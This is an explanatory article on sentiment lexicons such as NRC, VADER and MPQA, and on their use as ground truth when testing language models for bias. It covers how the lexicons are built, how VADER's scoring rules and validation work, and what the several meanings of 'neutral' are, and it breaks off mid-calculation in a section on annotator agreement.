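# Sentiment lexicons as ground truth for measuring bias in language models

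## What is a sentiment lexicon, and how does it become the ground truth of a bias test?

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each with a label or score for how positive or negative it is. Linguists and computer scientists use these lists in sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of attitudes and feelings in text. In the simplest case, a program looks up the words of a film review or a tweet and compares the number of positive and negative ones. More recently, researchers have also used the lists to help decide whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words) treats a word, a name or a social group more negatively than it should. The lexicon is then the standard of correctness, so the test's results depend heavily on what its entries mean and where they came from.

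### What an entry records

The simplest lexicons give each word a polarity of positive, negative or neutral. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the field, includes the sample entries *delighted* (positive), *death* and *shout* (both negative) and *furniture* (neutral). Only *delighted* names a feeling. *Death* is labeled negative because people associate it with bad feelings, and an entry records such an association whether or not the feeling is part of the word's meaning.

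Other lexicons give each word a valence, a number that expresses both polarity and strength. The scale runs from -5 to +5 in AFINN, a list of about 2,500 words; from -4 to +4 in VADER; and from 0 to 1 in the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon, which has some 20,000 words. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) quotes NRC valences of 0.918 for *delightful*, 0.840 for *vacation*, 0.653 for *whistle*, 0.408 for *consolation* and 0.115 for *torture*.

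Scores carry more information than labels, but a researcher who needs labels has to cut the scale somewhere, and whether a word counts as neutral depends in part on where. A single cut at 0.5 makes *consolation* negative and *whistle* positive. Mohammad, who made the NRC list, suggests rough cuts at 0.33 and 0.67 in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020), and these put both words in the middle. Mohammad also allows other cuts, including 0.5, but warns that the scores only rank words against one another, so the midpoint does not necessarily separate positive words from negative ones.

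A lexicon entry also describes a word on its own, outside any sentence. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) distinguishes a word's prior polarity, which a lexicon would list, from its contextual polarity, which is the polarity of the expression in which the word appears. In the paper's example, *trust* has a positive prior polarity, but in "National Environment Trust" it is part of an organisation's name and expresses no sentiment. A lexicon has one value for both cases. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this value generally stays the same whatever the sentence or the speaker's dialect or culture. Lexicons work to the extent that words keep their polarity across uses, and many do. Mohammad gives *excellent* and *cake* as examples of words that are positive in most of their uses, and *death* and *depression* as examples of words that are mostly negative.

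### How researchers build a lexicon

The oldest way to build a sentiment lexicon is to compile it by hand. The standard example is the General Inquirer, which Philip Stone and colleagues published in 1966. It grew out of content analysis and the psychology of word meaning, and it sorts words into many categories besides good and bad, such as strong and weak or active and passive. Jurafsky and Martin count 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words in it. Hand-compiled lists are small because expert labour is expensive.

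Crowd ratings divide the labour among many people, who are usually paid and work online. Mohammad and Turney (2013) built the NRC Emotion Lexicon this way in *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon*. Before rating *startle*, an annotator had to choose which of four words was closest to it in meaning: *automobile*, *shake*, *honesty* or *entertain*. This question identified people who did not know the word or were not paying attention, and steered the rest towards the intended sense. The annotator then rated how strongly the word was associated with each of eight emotions, on four levels from "not" to "strongly". Mohammad and Turney took the majority answer and collapsed the four levels into two. "Not" and "weakly" both became 0, so the lexicon does not distinguish a weak association from none.

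People find it easier to compare words than to give each one a number and stay consistent over hundreds of words. In best-worst scaling, the method behind the NRC valence scores, an annotator therefore sees four words and picks the most positive and the least positive. If the words are A, B, C and D, and the annotator picks A as most positive and D as least, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving open only whether B is more positive than C. A word's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators chose it as most positive, minus the share in which they chose it as least positive. The published list rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1.

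Automatic expansion starts with a few seed words whose polarity nobody disputes, such as *good* and *bad*, and uses them to label other words. One method uses a dictionary or thesaurus to add the synonyms of a positive word to the positive list and its antonyms to the negative list, then repeats the procedure with the enlarged lists. Another method infers the polarity of an unknown adjective from the known adjectives it is joined to, because writers tend to join adjectives of like polarity with "and" (*fair and legitimate*) and adjectives of opposite polarity with "but" (*fair but brutal*).

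Many newer methods rely on word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for a word; a program computes it from a large body of text in such a way that words occurring in similar contexts get similar vectors. To build a lexicon from embeddings, one averages the vectors of the positive seeds, V⁺, and those of the negative seeds, V⁻. The difference between the two averages is a direction that leads from the bad words to the good ones, and a word *w* with embedding E(*w*) gets the score

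score(*w*) = cos(E(*w*), V⁺ − V⁻),

the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and that direction. A high score means that *w* lies towards the positive seeds. The method has a known weakness, which Mohammad explains: opposites such as *good* and *bad* turn up in much the same sentences, so their vectors lie closer together than their meanings would suggest.

Online reviews are another source, since each comes with a star rating. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *disappointing* in film reviews rated from one to ten stars. Adjusted for the amount of text at each rating, the word is most common in reviews with three or four stars and less common in those with one. This method represents the word's sentiment as a distribution over the ten ratings, and a single label would lose that detail.

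Automatic methods can adapt to a domain and cover hundreds of thousands of words, whereas hand-made lists tend to have a few thousand entries. Lexicons often combine the two approaches. Minqing Hu and Bing Liu's 2004 list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words took its vocabulary from product reviews and its labels from a dictionary expansion. The MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon combines older lists with an automatically expanded one and includes labels added by hand.

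### Three uses in a bias test

A model shows sentiment bias when it treats a word, name or group as more positive or negative than is justified. Each test has its own standard for what is justified, so the lexicon's role varies from test to test.

When researchers test a model, they can use a sentiment lexicon's entry for a word as the gold label, the label they treat as correct. *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts* (Garg, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sets up such a test for masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks. In an example from *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the training procedure hides the last word of "lunch was delicious", and the model has to assign every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing word. Such a model computes a new vector for a word each time the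 word occurs, whereas older embeddings such as word2vec have one fixed vector per word.

Garg and colleagues took strongly positive and strongly negative words from VADER and neutral ones from the MPQA opinion corpus, an annotated collection of news text. In one of their two procedures, they added "It was" and a blank to the end of product, film and restaurant reviews, then measured the probability the model assigned to each lexicon word in the blank. A word counts as positive in the model if it is clearly more probable after favourable reviews than after unfavourable ones. If its gold label is neutral, the test records a sentiment bias. The positive and negative words serve only to check that the method works, so only the neutral words can show bias. This is awkward because the border between neutral and the other two classes is, as Mohammad concedes, somewhat fuzzy.

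Researchers can also use a lexicon to define a scale on which they then place social groups. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian train a simple statistical classifier to separate the embeddings of Hu and Liu's positive words from those of the negative words. They then use it to estimate the probability that each identity term is negative. Identity terms are words that name a social group or a member of one, such as nationalities and religions, and they don't need to be in the lexicon. Sweeney and Najafian hold that these terms have no sentiment of their own, so any difference between terms within a category is unfair.

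The calculation is similar to the one that builds lexicons from embeddings. When the word is an ordinary adjective, a researcher accepts the resulting number as its sentiment and adds it to the lexicon, but when the word is the name of a nationality, the researcher reports the number as bias. This distinction depends on a judgement about which words ought to be neutral, and embeddings cannot supply that judgement. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) used large sentiment lexicons to look for loaded associations along many social dimensions. The causes of such associations are often unclear and probably various, and the paper questions whether "bias" is a valid name for all of them.

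Finally, a lexicon can score text that a model has written. Researchers rarely use masked models for this, since they do not normally produce running text. The researcher prompts a generative model about different groups and compares the sentiment of the answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest scoring rule. A program adds up the positive words in a text, weighted by strength if the lexicon includes strengths, and does the same for the negative words. It labels the text positive if the ratio of positive to negative exceeds a chosen threshold. VADER adds rules for context and returns a compound score between -1 and +1.

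Recent studies still use lexicons this way. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, scores model responses with VADER and treats a higher positive score as a more favourable response. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) counts a completion as positive if it scores 0.5 or higher and negative if it scores -0.5 or lower. It set these cut-offs using texts whose sentiment was already known. Both studies also measure regard, which is how favourably a text presents a person or group, rather than its overall tone. For example, "She fought bravely through a terrible illness" uses grim words but presents the woman favourably.

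*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, sorts bias metrics by whether they use a model's embeddings, its probabilities or the text it generates. It gives lexicons their own heading only under generated text, for metrics that check each word of the output against a ready-made list. But Sweeney and Najafian work with embeddings and Garg and colleagues with probabilities, and both methods depend on a lexicon just as much, so that heading leaves out a good part of lexicons' influence.

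### Who is wrong when model and lexicon disagree?

All three uses depend on an assumption about the lexicon that few papers state as openly as Sweeney and Najafian do: "We trust these labels to be unbiased". They explain that if the labels are unbiased, and the classifier is simple enough to add little bias of its own, any unfairness in the results must come from the embeddings. That inference is sound if the assumption is true, but the test cannot confirm it.

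Wilson and colleagues note that any existing lexicon will have some noise and errors. They treat *reason* as a positive word but say in a footnote that this is open to question, because its more frequent senses concern intention, not sentiment. If a lexicon lists *reason* as positive and a model treats it as neutral, a test that uses the lexicon as ground truth would count the model's correct answer as an error.

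Makers of lexicons do not always claim that their entries are correct. For the NRC lists, Mohammad asked annotators how speakers of the language perceive a word, and states that the entries are not "right" or "correct" associations. They reflect a word's dominant sense when it was rated and the majority view of the people who rated it. Some reflect prejudice, such as the low valence scores that Mohammad mentions for certain demographic groups. A model that had learned the same prejudice would produce scores that match the lexicon's, and would wrongly pass the bias test.

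Despite these problems, the lists still have value as a standard. People made many of them without reference to the model under test, and anyone can inspect an entry and dispute it. Raters also agree well on many words, so if a model treated *torture* as a pleasant word, we would conclude that the model was wrong.

How much harm a faulty label does also depends on its use. In an answer key, one wrong label can produce one false finding of bias, or hide a real one. On a scale that rests on thousands of words, a few stray labels should matter little, but a slant that runs through the whole list can tilt the scale. With scored text the point of interest is usually a difference between groups. If the measured score of a text is its true sentiment plus an error, the measured gap between groups A and B is

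(true A − true B) + (error A − error B).

When the tool errs equally for both groups, the second bracket is zero and the comparison still holds. It fails under differential error, meaning error that differs in size or direction between groups. Mohammad advises users to prefer comparisons to absolute readings, and large amounts of text to single sentences. Scoring thousands of completions for two groups can follow that advice, but declaring a single word biased because it departs from its label is much harder to reconcile with it.

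When a model's output disagrees with the lexicon, the error may lie in the model or in the lexicon. There may also be no error, if the model's output reflects one common use of a word and the raters had another in mind. To blame the model, a researcher needs evidence beyond the label itself that the label holds for the sense, sentence and speakers involved in the test.

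## How were VADER's word scores made, and how does it score a text?

VADER, the Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning, consists of a sentiment lexicon of about 7,500 entries and a short program that combines their valences into one score for a text. Bias researchers do not always use both. Garg and colleagues used only words and labels from the lexicon, while *AccessEval* runs whole model responses through the program. Evidence that the program scores texts well therefore does not necessarily show that each entry is right.

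### Ten ratings for each word

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built the VADER lexicon for social media text, which older lexicons handled badly. Their main example of an older lexicon is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a text analysis program popular with psychologists. Its two main sentiment categories contain 905 words, with no emoticons, acronyms or slang. LIWC also doesn't rate how positive or negative each word is, so a tool that uses it would give "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score.

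Hutto and Gilbert drew candidates for VADER's word list from LIWC, the General Inquirer and ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words), a set of 1,034 words rated for pleasantness. They added a full list of Western-style emoticons, acronyms such as *LOL* and slang such as *meh* and *giggly*, bringing the total to over 9,000 candidates.

They then hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Ten raters scored each candidate, without a surrounding sentence, in whole numbers from -4 ("Extremely Negative") to +4 ("Extremely Positive"). Zero stood for "Neutral (or Neither, N/A)", so raters gave the same score whether they found a word neutral or thought the question did not apply to it. Each word's valence was the mean of its ten ratings, such as 0.9 for *okay*, 1.9 for *good*, 3.1 for *great*, -1.5 for *sucks* and -2.5 for *horrible*.

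A candidate entered the lexicon only if its mean rating was not zero and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings were, was below 2.5. sentibank's *VADER*, a documentation page for a collection of sentiment lexicons, lists 7,517 that passed, about 4,200 of them negative and 3,300 positive.

The standard deviation limit of 2.5 is lenient. If six raters give a word +2 and four give it -2, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 2, so the word enters the lexicon as mildly positive even though four of the ten raters scored it negative. Words with high means cannot be this divisive. For a word to average 3.1, as *great* does, at most one of the ten raters can have scored it negative. Garg and colleagues used only VADER's strongest words, so they avoided most contested entries.

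The rule against mean scores of zero matters more for bias tests, because it leaves VADER without a neutral class. A word that all ten raters score 0 drops out, but if one of them scores it +1 instead, it stays as a very faint positive with a valence of 0.1. Researchers also cannot assume that a missing word is neutral. It may be missing because the raters agreed that it was neutral, because their positive and negative scores cancelled exactly, because they disagreed too widely, or because it was never a candidate. Garg and colleagues therefore had to get their neutral words from another source.

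### What the quality controls did to disagreement

Online raters sometimes click at random, and Hutto and Gilbert did more than most researchers to prevent this. Their controls probably removed careless ratings, but they also removed some honest disagreement, and we can't determine from the published ratings how much of each they removed.

Every rater had to score at least 80% on a college-level test of English reading. This keeps out people who would guess at word meanings. It also limits the pool to good readers of standard English, so the data leaves out any different reactions among other speakers. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a rater knows the slang and acronyms that set VADER apart from older lists.

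Raters who passed then did a training session where they had to match the known average ratings of sample words, emoticons, phrases and tweets at least 90% of the time. This was meant to make everyone use the scale in the same way. However, a person who understood the scale but reacted differently to the samples would also have failed.

Raters were also checked as they worked. Each batch of 25 items contained five "golden items" whose rating distribution Hutto and Gilbert already knew. They discarded all 25 of a rater's scores if the rater was more than one standard deviation from the known mean on three or more of the golden items. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. An honest rater who varied exactly as much as everyone else, independently on each item, would then fail the check in about 19% of batches. Raters fresh from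 training may well have varied less, but the rule could still reject careful raters whose opinions were far from the average.

The last control was a bonus for agreeing with the group. Raters earned $0.25 per batch, plus another $0.25 if they came within 1.5 standard deviations of the group mean on at least 20 of the 25 items. Hutto and Gilbert report that for most batches at least 90% of raters got the bonus, and they take this as a sign of high quality. It is a weak sign, because the accepted range widens when raters disagree. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 89% of raters would earn the bonus however much they disagreed.

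Along with the bonus, raters received an instruction to choose the score they thought "most other people" would choose. In early trials, this wording produced a much smaller standard deviation and no significant change in the mean. That helps a tool meant to predict how a typical reader takes a tweet, because fewer raters are needed to get the same averages, but it can hide disagreement about a word. Take again the word that six people find positive and four find negative. If all ten believe the positive view is more common, all ten may enter +2, and the filter for standard deviations above 2.5 will not catch the word. Disagreement is also hidden when one community uses a word warmly but most outsiders take it as an insult, because a rater from that community who follows the instruction will score it as an insult.

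So a VADER valence estimates what screened and trained raters expected the majority to feel about a word on its own. Mohammad asked raters for the NRC lists how speakers of the language perceive a word, which has a similar effect. The number of raters also limits precision, but adding more raters under the same instruction would not restore the missing disagreement.

### From word scores to a compound score

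A plain sum of word scores ignores grammar, and VADER's program partly corrects for this. To find which features matter, Hutto and Gilbert used an existing sentiment tool to select the 400 most positive and 400 most negative tweets out of 10,000. Two experts scored these by hand and looked for features that changed the intensity of the sentiment. They identified five: exclamation marks, capitals, degree words such as *extremely*, the conjunction *but*, and negation.

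Hutto and Gilbert then ran an experiment to measure the size of some of these effects. They took 30 tweets and wrote six to ten versions of each, for example "Yay. Another good phone interview." and "YAY! Another GOOD phone interview!" They mixed the resulting 200 tweets with 800 others and had 30 raters score all 1,000. The average differences in score between versions became constants in the program, although the values don't match exactly. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, lists the constants for the version in the Natural Language Toolkit, a widely used software library for language processing.

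| Feature | Average change in the raters' scores | Change the program makes |
|---|---|---|
| One exclamation mark | 0.291 | 0.292 |
| A second | 0.215 | 0.292 |
| A third | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| A fourth | not reported | 0.292 |
| Word in capitals | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Degree word | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Negation | not reported | multiplies by -0.74 |
| "But" | not reported | multiplies by 0.5 before it, 1.5 after it |

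VADER adds the same amount for each exclamation mark, up to four, although each extra mark raised the raters' scores by less than the one before. Three marks add 0.876 to VADER's sum, but they raised the raters' scores by 0.714 in total. The original paper reports no measurements to support the factors for negation and *but*.

VADER looks up each word of a text in the lexicon and gives it the listed valence, or 0 if the word is not there. It moves the valence 0.733 further from zero if the word is in capitals and the rest of the text is not. Next it checks the three preceding words. A strengthening word such as *very* moves the valence 0.293 further from zero, a weakening one such as *slightly* moves it 0.293 toward zero, and both have a little less effect when they are further from the word. A negation multiplies the valence by -0.74. Seven idioms have fixed scores, including "the bomb"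 (3) and "kiss of death" (-1.5). If the text contains *but*, VADER halves the valences before it and increases those after it by half. It then adds up the valences, and exclamation marks move the total further from zero.

The total, *s*, has no fixed limits, so the program converts it to a compound score between -1 and +1:

compound = *s* / √(*s*² + 15).

According to a comment in the code, the constant 15 approximates the largest expected sum. The formula compresses large sums, so doubling *s* from 4 to 8 raises the compound score only from 0.72 to 0.90.

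Hutto and Gilbert's own example for the *but* rule is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". The lexicon has *great* at 3.1 and *horrible* at -2.5, and none of the other words has a valence. The calculation is

*s* = (3.1 × 0.5) + (-2.5 × 1.5) = 1.55 - 3.75 = -2.2

compound = -2.2 / √(4.84 + 15) ≈ -0.494.

With *and* in place of *but*, the sum would be 3.1 - 2.5 = 0.6 and the compound score 0.15. If the service came first and the food second, still with *but*, the compound score would be 0.66. The two word valences are the same in all three sentences, so the sign of the score depends here on the conjunction and the word order. The scores agree with how most people would read the sentences, which is an advantage over counting words.

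VADER handles negation less well. Hutto and Gilbert found that checking the three words before a sentiment word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses its polarity. Even when the rule applies, the score can be misleading. "The food is not horrible" gets a sum of 1.85 and a compound score of 0.43, almost the same as the 0.44 for "The food is good", although most diners would take the first as faint praise and the second as a recommendation.

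VADER scores "The food is very good" at 0.49 and "The food is so good" at 0.58, because a condition that seems meant for the phrase "never so" also applies to *so* by itself and multiplies the valence by 1.25. The sentibank page lists 15 duplicate entries in the lexicon file. Two emoticons have duplicates with opposite signs: *d:* appears with 1.2 and -2.9, and *d=* with 1.5 and -3.0. The program keeps whichever value appears last in the file.

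The program also produces a "neutral" figure, which is easy to misread because it includes words that no rater judged neutral. *About the Scoring*, in the documentation of the original vaderSentiment package, describes the positive, neutral and negative figures as proportions of the text. In the package's *Python Code Example*, the sentence "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny." has a compound score of 0.8316 and a neutral share of 0.254. That share comes from *VADER*, *is* and *and*, which have no valence in the lexicon. For the same reason, a hashtag such as "#BAD" counts as 0 unless the user removes the hash sign.

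A whole text is neutral if its compound score lies between two cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert set these at -0.05 and +0.05. A sum of about 0.2 is enough to pass them, so a text with one weakly positive word usually counts as positive. The vaderSentiment documentation gives -0.5 and +0.5 as typical values, which require a sum of about 2.24. The sentence about great food and horrible service is negative by the narrow cut-offs and just inside neutral by the wide ones.

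### How well VADER did on whole texts

To test the complete tool, Hutto and Gilbert collected short texts and had 20 new raters score them, with the same screening, training and checks as before. The texts were 4,200 tweets, including 200 they wrote themselves to test the grammatical rules; 10,605 snippets from film reviews; 3,708 snippets from reviews of five products; and 5,190 snippets from *New York Times* opinion pieces. They treated the mean of the 20 ratings as the correct score for each text.

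On tweets, VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with these means, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individual raters reached 0.888. Hutto and Gilbert also sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative and calculated F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of texts given a label that were labeled correctly) with recall (the share of texts that should have a label that were given it). VADER scored 0.96 and individual raters 0.84.

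The frequent remark that VADER outperforms humans comes from the second comparison and needs qualifying. The standard was itself an average of human ratings, so the result means that VADER predicts the average of 20 people better than one person does. A single rater can also lose points through rounding. If a tweet is mildly positive on average and one person scores it 0, that counts as an error, while VADER can give it a small positive score because it uses decimals. VADER's close match to the crowd's average is useful, but it did not detect anything in the tweets that people had missed.

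VADER also did far better on tweets than on reviews and opinion pieces. According to sentibank, it had a higher F1 than all seven rival lexicons on each of the four kinds of text, but its performance was exceptional only on social media. Even for tweets, 0.96 is surprisingly high. Hutto and Gilbert note that other systems of the time tended to reach accuracies of around 60% when sorting social media text into three classes. A gap that wide suggests their tweets were easier to classify than others, or suited VADER unusually well.

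Later tests support the same conclusion. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018) cites a comparison of 22 tools in which VADER came first on one set of tweets, with an average F1 of 0.988 over the positive and negative classes. *Leveraging ChatGPT As Text Annotation Tool For Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that VADER had an accuracy of 69% on Amazon reviews and 47% on tweets about football, where its F1 for the neutral class was only 0.25. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) tested many lexicons on film reviews that were either positive or negative. VADER's word list had an F1 of 0.60 without training, compared with 0.71 for Hu and Liu's older list.

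In a more favourable result, *Sentiment Analysis of Acceptance TVET Online Courses on the Skill Academy App* found that VADER's labels for app reviews agreed with users' star ratings in 80.55% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.533, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 58% of cases. The paper presents this as proof that VADER captures what users felt, but a kappa of 0.533 is only moderate on the scale it cites.

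*SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2015) compared 24 methods on 18 collections of text and found that none was best on all of them. It recommends that users check which method suits their own data. A good score on tweets from 2014 is therefore some evidence that VADER will do well on similar tweets, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on a language model's answer about disability or religion.

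### Why good tweet scores do not validate each word

VADER's good performance on tweets doesn't show that every one of its word scores is correct. The test checked sums of word scores, and a sum can be right even when one of the scores in it is wrong. Most of the word scores are probably roughly correct, at least for common words in the senses usual on Twitter.

In "The food was great and the service okay", *great* has a valence of 3.1 and *okay* 0.9, which gives a sum of 4.0 and a compound score of 0.72. If the lexicon had *okay* at -0.9 by mistake, the sum would be 2.2 and the score 0.49. That is still well above the cut-off of 0.05, so the sentence would count as correctly classified in the F1 test. Sentiment words often appear together, and a strong one can hide an error in a weaker one. The correlation is more sensitive to such an error, but it is also calculated over the whole collection,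 so it cannot identify the faulty entry.

Common words also largely determine the accuracy on the tweets. Reversing the sign of a word that occurs in only one of the 4,200 tweets can change the accuracy by at most 0.024 percentage points, and the test does not check words that occur in none of them. In an answer key for a language model, a rare word can count as much as *good*, so an error with a negligible effect on the tweet accuracy can make one of the key's answers wrong.

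VADER's rules account for part of its accuracy. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to nine other lexicons, most did far better than with a simple average of positive and negative words, even though the word labels were unchanged. Hutto and Gilbert report a smaller gain in their own tests, an average of 2.1% in F1. They applied the same rules to every lexicon they compared, so VADER's lead on tweets must come from its word list. The likely reason is that the list covers more of the words used in tweets. LIWC, the General Inquirer, ANEW and Hu and Liu's list wrongly classed many tweets as neutral, presumably because they lacked the slang, acronyms and emoticons that the tweets contained. A list can do better on this test just by including *sux*, whether it scores the word -1.5 or -2.5.

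Validating a single label would require asking new people about that word, preferably in the sense and setting where the label will be used. For most entries, the only direct evidence is the original ten ratings. Anyone can look these up in the lexicon file, which lists every rating along with the mean and standard deviation, as described in vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. The program uses only the mean, so two words with the same mean have the same effect on a score, even if the raters agreed on one and split on the other.

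## What does the MPQA lexicon label, and what does "neutral" mean in it?

VADER has no neutral class, so Garg and colleagues took the neutral words for their bias test from MPQA. MPQA stands for Multi-perspective Question Answering, and two resources share the name. The MPQA opinion corpus is a collection of news articles in which annotators marked expressions of opinion and feeling and judged each one in the context of its sentence. The MPQA subjectivity lexicon is a list of over 8,000 words, each labeled on its own. Both use the label "neutral", but with different meanings, and under either meaning a neutral word can still be closely connected to sentiment.

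### Expressions in the corpus

*Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* (Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie, 2004) describes the project that produced the MPQA corpus. Annotators read English-language versions of articles from the world press and marked private states, which are mental or emotional states such as beliefs, fears and intentions. A word or phrase that expresses a private state is subjective. In "The U.S. fears a spill-over of the anti-terrorist campaign", the verb *fears* names the state directly. When a speaker calls a report "full of absurdities", the choice of words conveys the speaker's private state without naming it.

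These annotations did not consistently record polarity. Wilson and colleagues therefore had three annotators tag every subjective expression in the corpus, nearly 20,000 in 535 documents, as positive, negative, both or neutral. The annotators chose a tag only after interpreting the whole sentence. For example, they tagged "have not succeeded, and will never succeed" as positive in a sentence about attempts to break the will of a "valiant people", because it is good that such attempts fail.

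Annotators used the "neutral" tag for every subjective expression that did not convey a sentiment, which Wilson and colleagues define as a positive or negative emotion, evaluation or stance. One example is *feels* in a remark that a hospital "feels no different than a hospital in the states". The speaker reports an impression that is neither good nor bad. About 45% of the expressions got this tag, and they are a mixed group. Wilson (2008) later introduced separate labels for other attitudes, including agreement, arguing, intention and speculation, in *Fine-Grained Subjectivity and Sentiment Analysis*.

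### Where the word list came from

The lexicon dates from 2005, when Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann used it in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis* to train a program that predicts the polarity of expressions in the corpus. The download page, MPQA's *Subjectivity Lexicon*, still offers that version and calls it a list of subjectivity clues. A subjectivity clue is a word that often signals a private state, even if the word itself is neither positive nor negative. Mohammad, Dunne and Dorr (2009) call the same list the Pittsburgh subjectivity lexicon.

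Most of the clues came from earlier work by Ellen Riloff, Janyce Wiebe and Theresa Wilson. According to Wilson, the collection behind them took some words from reference works on English verbs, which group verbs by meaning, such as judgment (*vilify*), desire (*pine*) and feeling (*dread*). Programs found others, for instance by starting from the adjectives and verbs in newspaper editorials and finding words that appear in similar contexts. Both people and programs selected words as signs of opinion, so a word could qualify without being positive or negative.

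Wilson and colleagues enlarged the list with a dictionary and a thesaurus. They also added words that they judged potentially subjective from the General Inquirer, a hand-made lexicon from 1966. Their lexicon included about 70% of the General Inquirer's positive words and 80% of its negative ones. Based on Jurafsky and Martin's counts for those two lists, that is roughly 3,200 words, well over a third of the MPQA lexicon.

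Wilson and colleagues mostly kept the polarity of words that already had one in an older list, but they changed about 80 labels they strongly disagreed with. For example, they changed *apocalypse* from positive, its label in the General Inquirer, to negative. Su and Markert (2008), in *Eliciting Subjectivity and Polarity Judgements on Word Senses*, note that the General Inquirer's labels seem to come from a single researcher and follow a rather ad hoc idea of polarity. For example, *improvement* is positive, while *amelioration* has no polarity. If the General Inquirer and MPQA agree about a word, this may be one person's judgement counted twice. VADER is a better cross-check because its makers had new people rate the candidate words they took from the General Inquirer.

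### Strong and weak clues

Each entry in the lexicon has a prior polarity and a reliability tag. Words that are subjective in most contexts have the tag *strongsubj*, and words with only certain subjective uses have *weaksubj*. Among the entries that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, *abase* is *strongsubj* and *abandon* is *weaksubj*, and both are negative.

The strong and weak tags mark how dependably a word signals a private state, not how intense its sentiment is. In an example from Wilson, *evil* is a strong clue and *good* a weak one, presumably because *good* has more uses that express no opinion. A researcher who keeps only the strong clues to get the most emotional words would be selecting for dependability instead of intensity, and would lose *good*. VADER's valences are better suited to that purpose.

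The tag is a rough measure even of reliability. Wilson tried a simple rule that treats every occurrence of a strong clue in the corpus as subjective. The rule was 61.3% accurate, compared with 77.4% for a trained program that also used the surrounding text.

### What "neutral" means for a word

Wilson and colleagues labeled a word's prior polarity by what the word seems to evoke out of context. If it had both positive and negative meanings, they chose the polarity that seemed more common. They reserved "both" for words that are positive and negative at the same time, such as *bittersweet* and *brag*. People who brag express something positive about themselves, but saying that someone is bragging is a criticism. They labeled a word neutral if it evoked nothing positive or negative.

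By these rules, 33.1% of the clues are positive, 59.7% negative, 0.3% both and 6.9% neutral (about 570 entries). The neutral entries include the verbs *think*, *feel* and *look*, and words that strengthen or qualify others, like *deeply*, *practically* and *entirely*.

The definition of "neutral" by itself is close to what a bias test needs, but the way the neutral words were chosen is a problem. Wilson and colleagues kept them because they are good clues that someone is expressing a sentiment, as in "feels slighted", "feels satisfied" and "look forward to". *Deeply* is neither positive nor negative, but it often appears with words that are. In a sample of the corpus, 234 of 1,032 occurrences of neutral clues (23%) were in expressions that the annotators had tagged positive, negative or both.

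*Furniture*, an example Mohammad gives of a neutral word, is neutral in a different sense. It does not normally signal an opinion, so it would not qualify as a subjectivity clue. The neutral entries in MPQA are therefore an unrepresentative sample of neutral English words, because many of them help people express feelings and few, if any, simply name things.

A researcher also can't assume that words missing from the lexicon are neutral. Su and Markert treat subjectivity and polarity as separate properties and give *tuberculosis* as an example. A sentence can mention the disease without expressing an opinion, but most people associate the word with something bad. Someone compiling a list of subjective words could reasonably leave it out. Stony Brook University's *Connotation Lexicon* covers such associations, including those of seemingly objective words like *intelligence* and *cheesecake*.

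In the corpus, "neutral" has two further meanings. It is the lowest level of intensity in MPQA's annotation scheme. *Said*, for example, has a neutral intensity because the verb adds nothing to the strength of the opinion it reports. Wilson and colleagues also counted lexicon words as neutral when they occurred in plain factual statements, because they needed a correct answer for every occurrence to test their programs.

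| Label | What it applies to | What "neutral" means |
|---|---|---|
| Prior polarity in the lexicon | A word out of context | The word evokes nothing positive or negative |
| Polarity tag in the corpus | A subjective expression in its sentence | The expression conveys a private state other than a positive or negative sentiment |
| Intensity tag in the corpus | An expression in its sentence | The wording adds no strength to the private state |
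| Correct answer in the program tests | One occurrence of a lexicon word | The occurrence is in a neutral expression or outside any subjective expression |

Confusing the lexicon's labels with the correct answers used to test the program could seriously distort a bias test. In "Gavin Elementary School was condemned in April 2004", *condemned* refers to an official decision about a building and expresses no opinion, so the correct answer for this occurrence is neutral. A list of neutral words compiled from such occurrences would include *condemned*. A language model that treated the word as negative would then appear biased, although most readers would agree that the word is negative. The lexicon's own neutral entries don't have this particular problem, because Wilson and colleagues judged those words out of context.

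### How well annotators agreed on the corpus

Hoffmann and Wilson, two of the three authors, independently tagged 447 subjective expressions from ten documents to test whether people could apply the polarity tags consistently. The rows below show one annotator's tags and the columns show the other's, so the diagonal from 123 to 3 shows how many expressions they tagged the same way.

| | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Both |
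|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 123 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| **Positive** | 16 | 73 | 5 | 2 |
| **Negative** | 14 | 2 | 167 | 1 |
| **Both** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The annotators agreed on 366 expressions, or 82%. The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is

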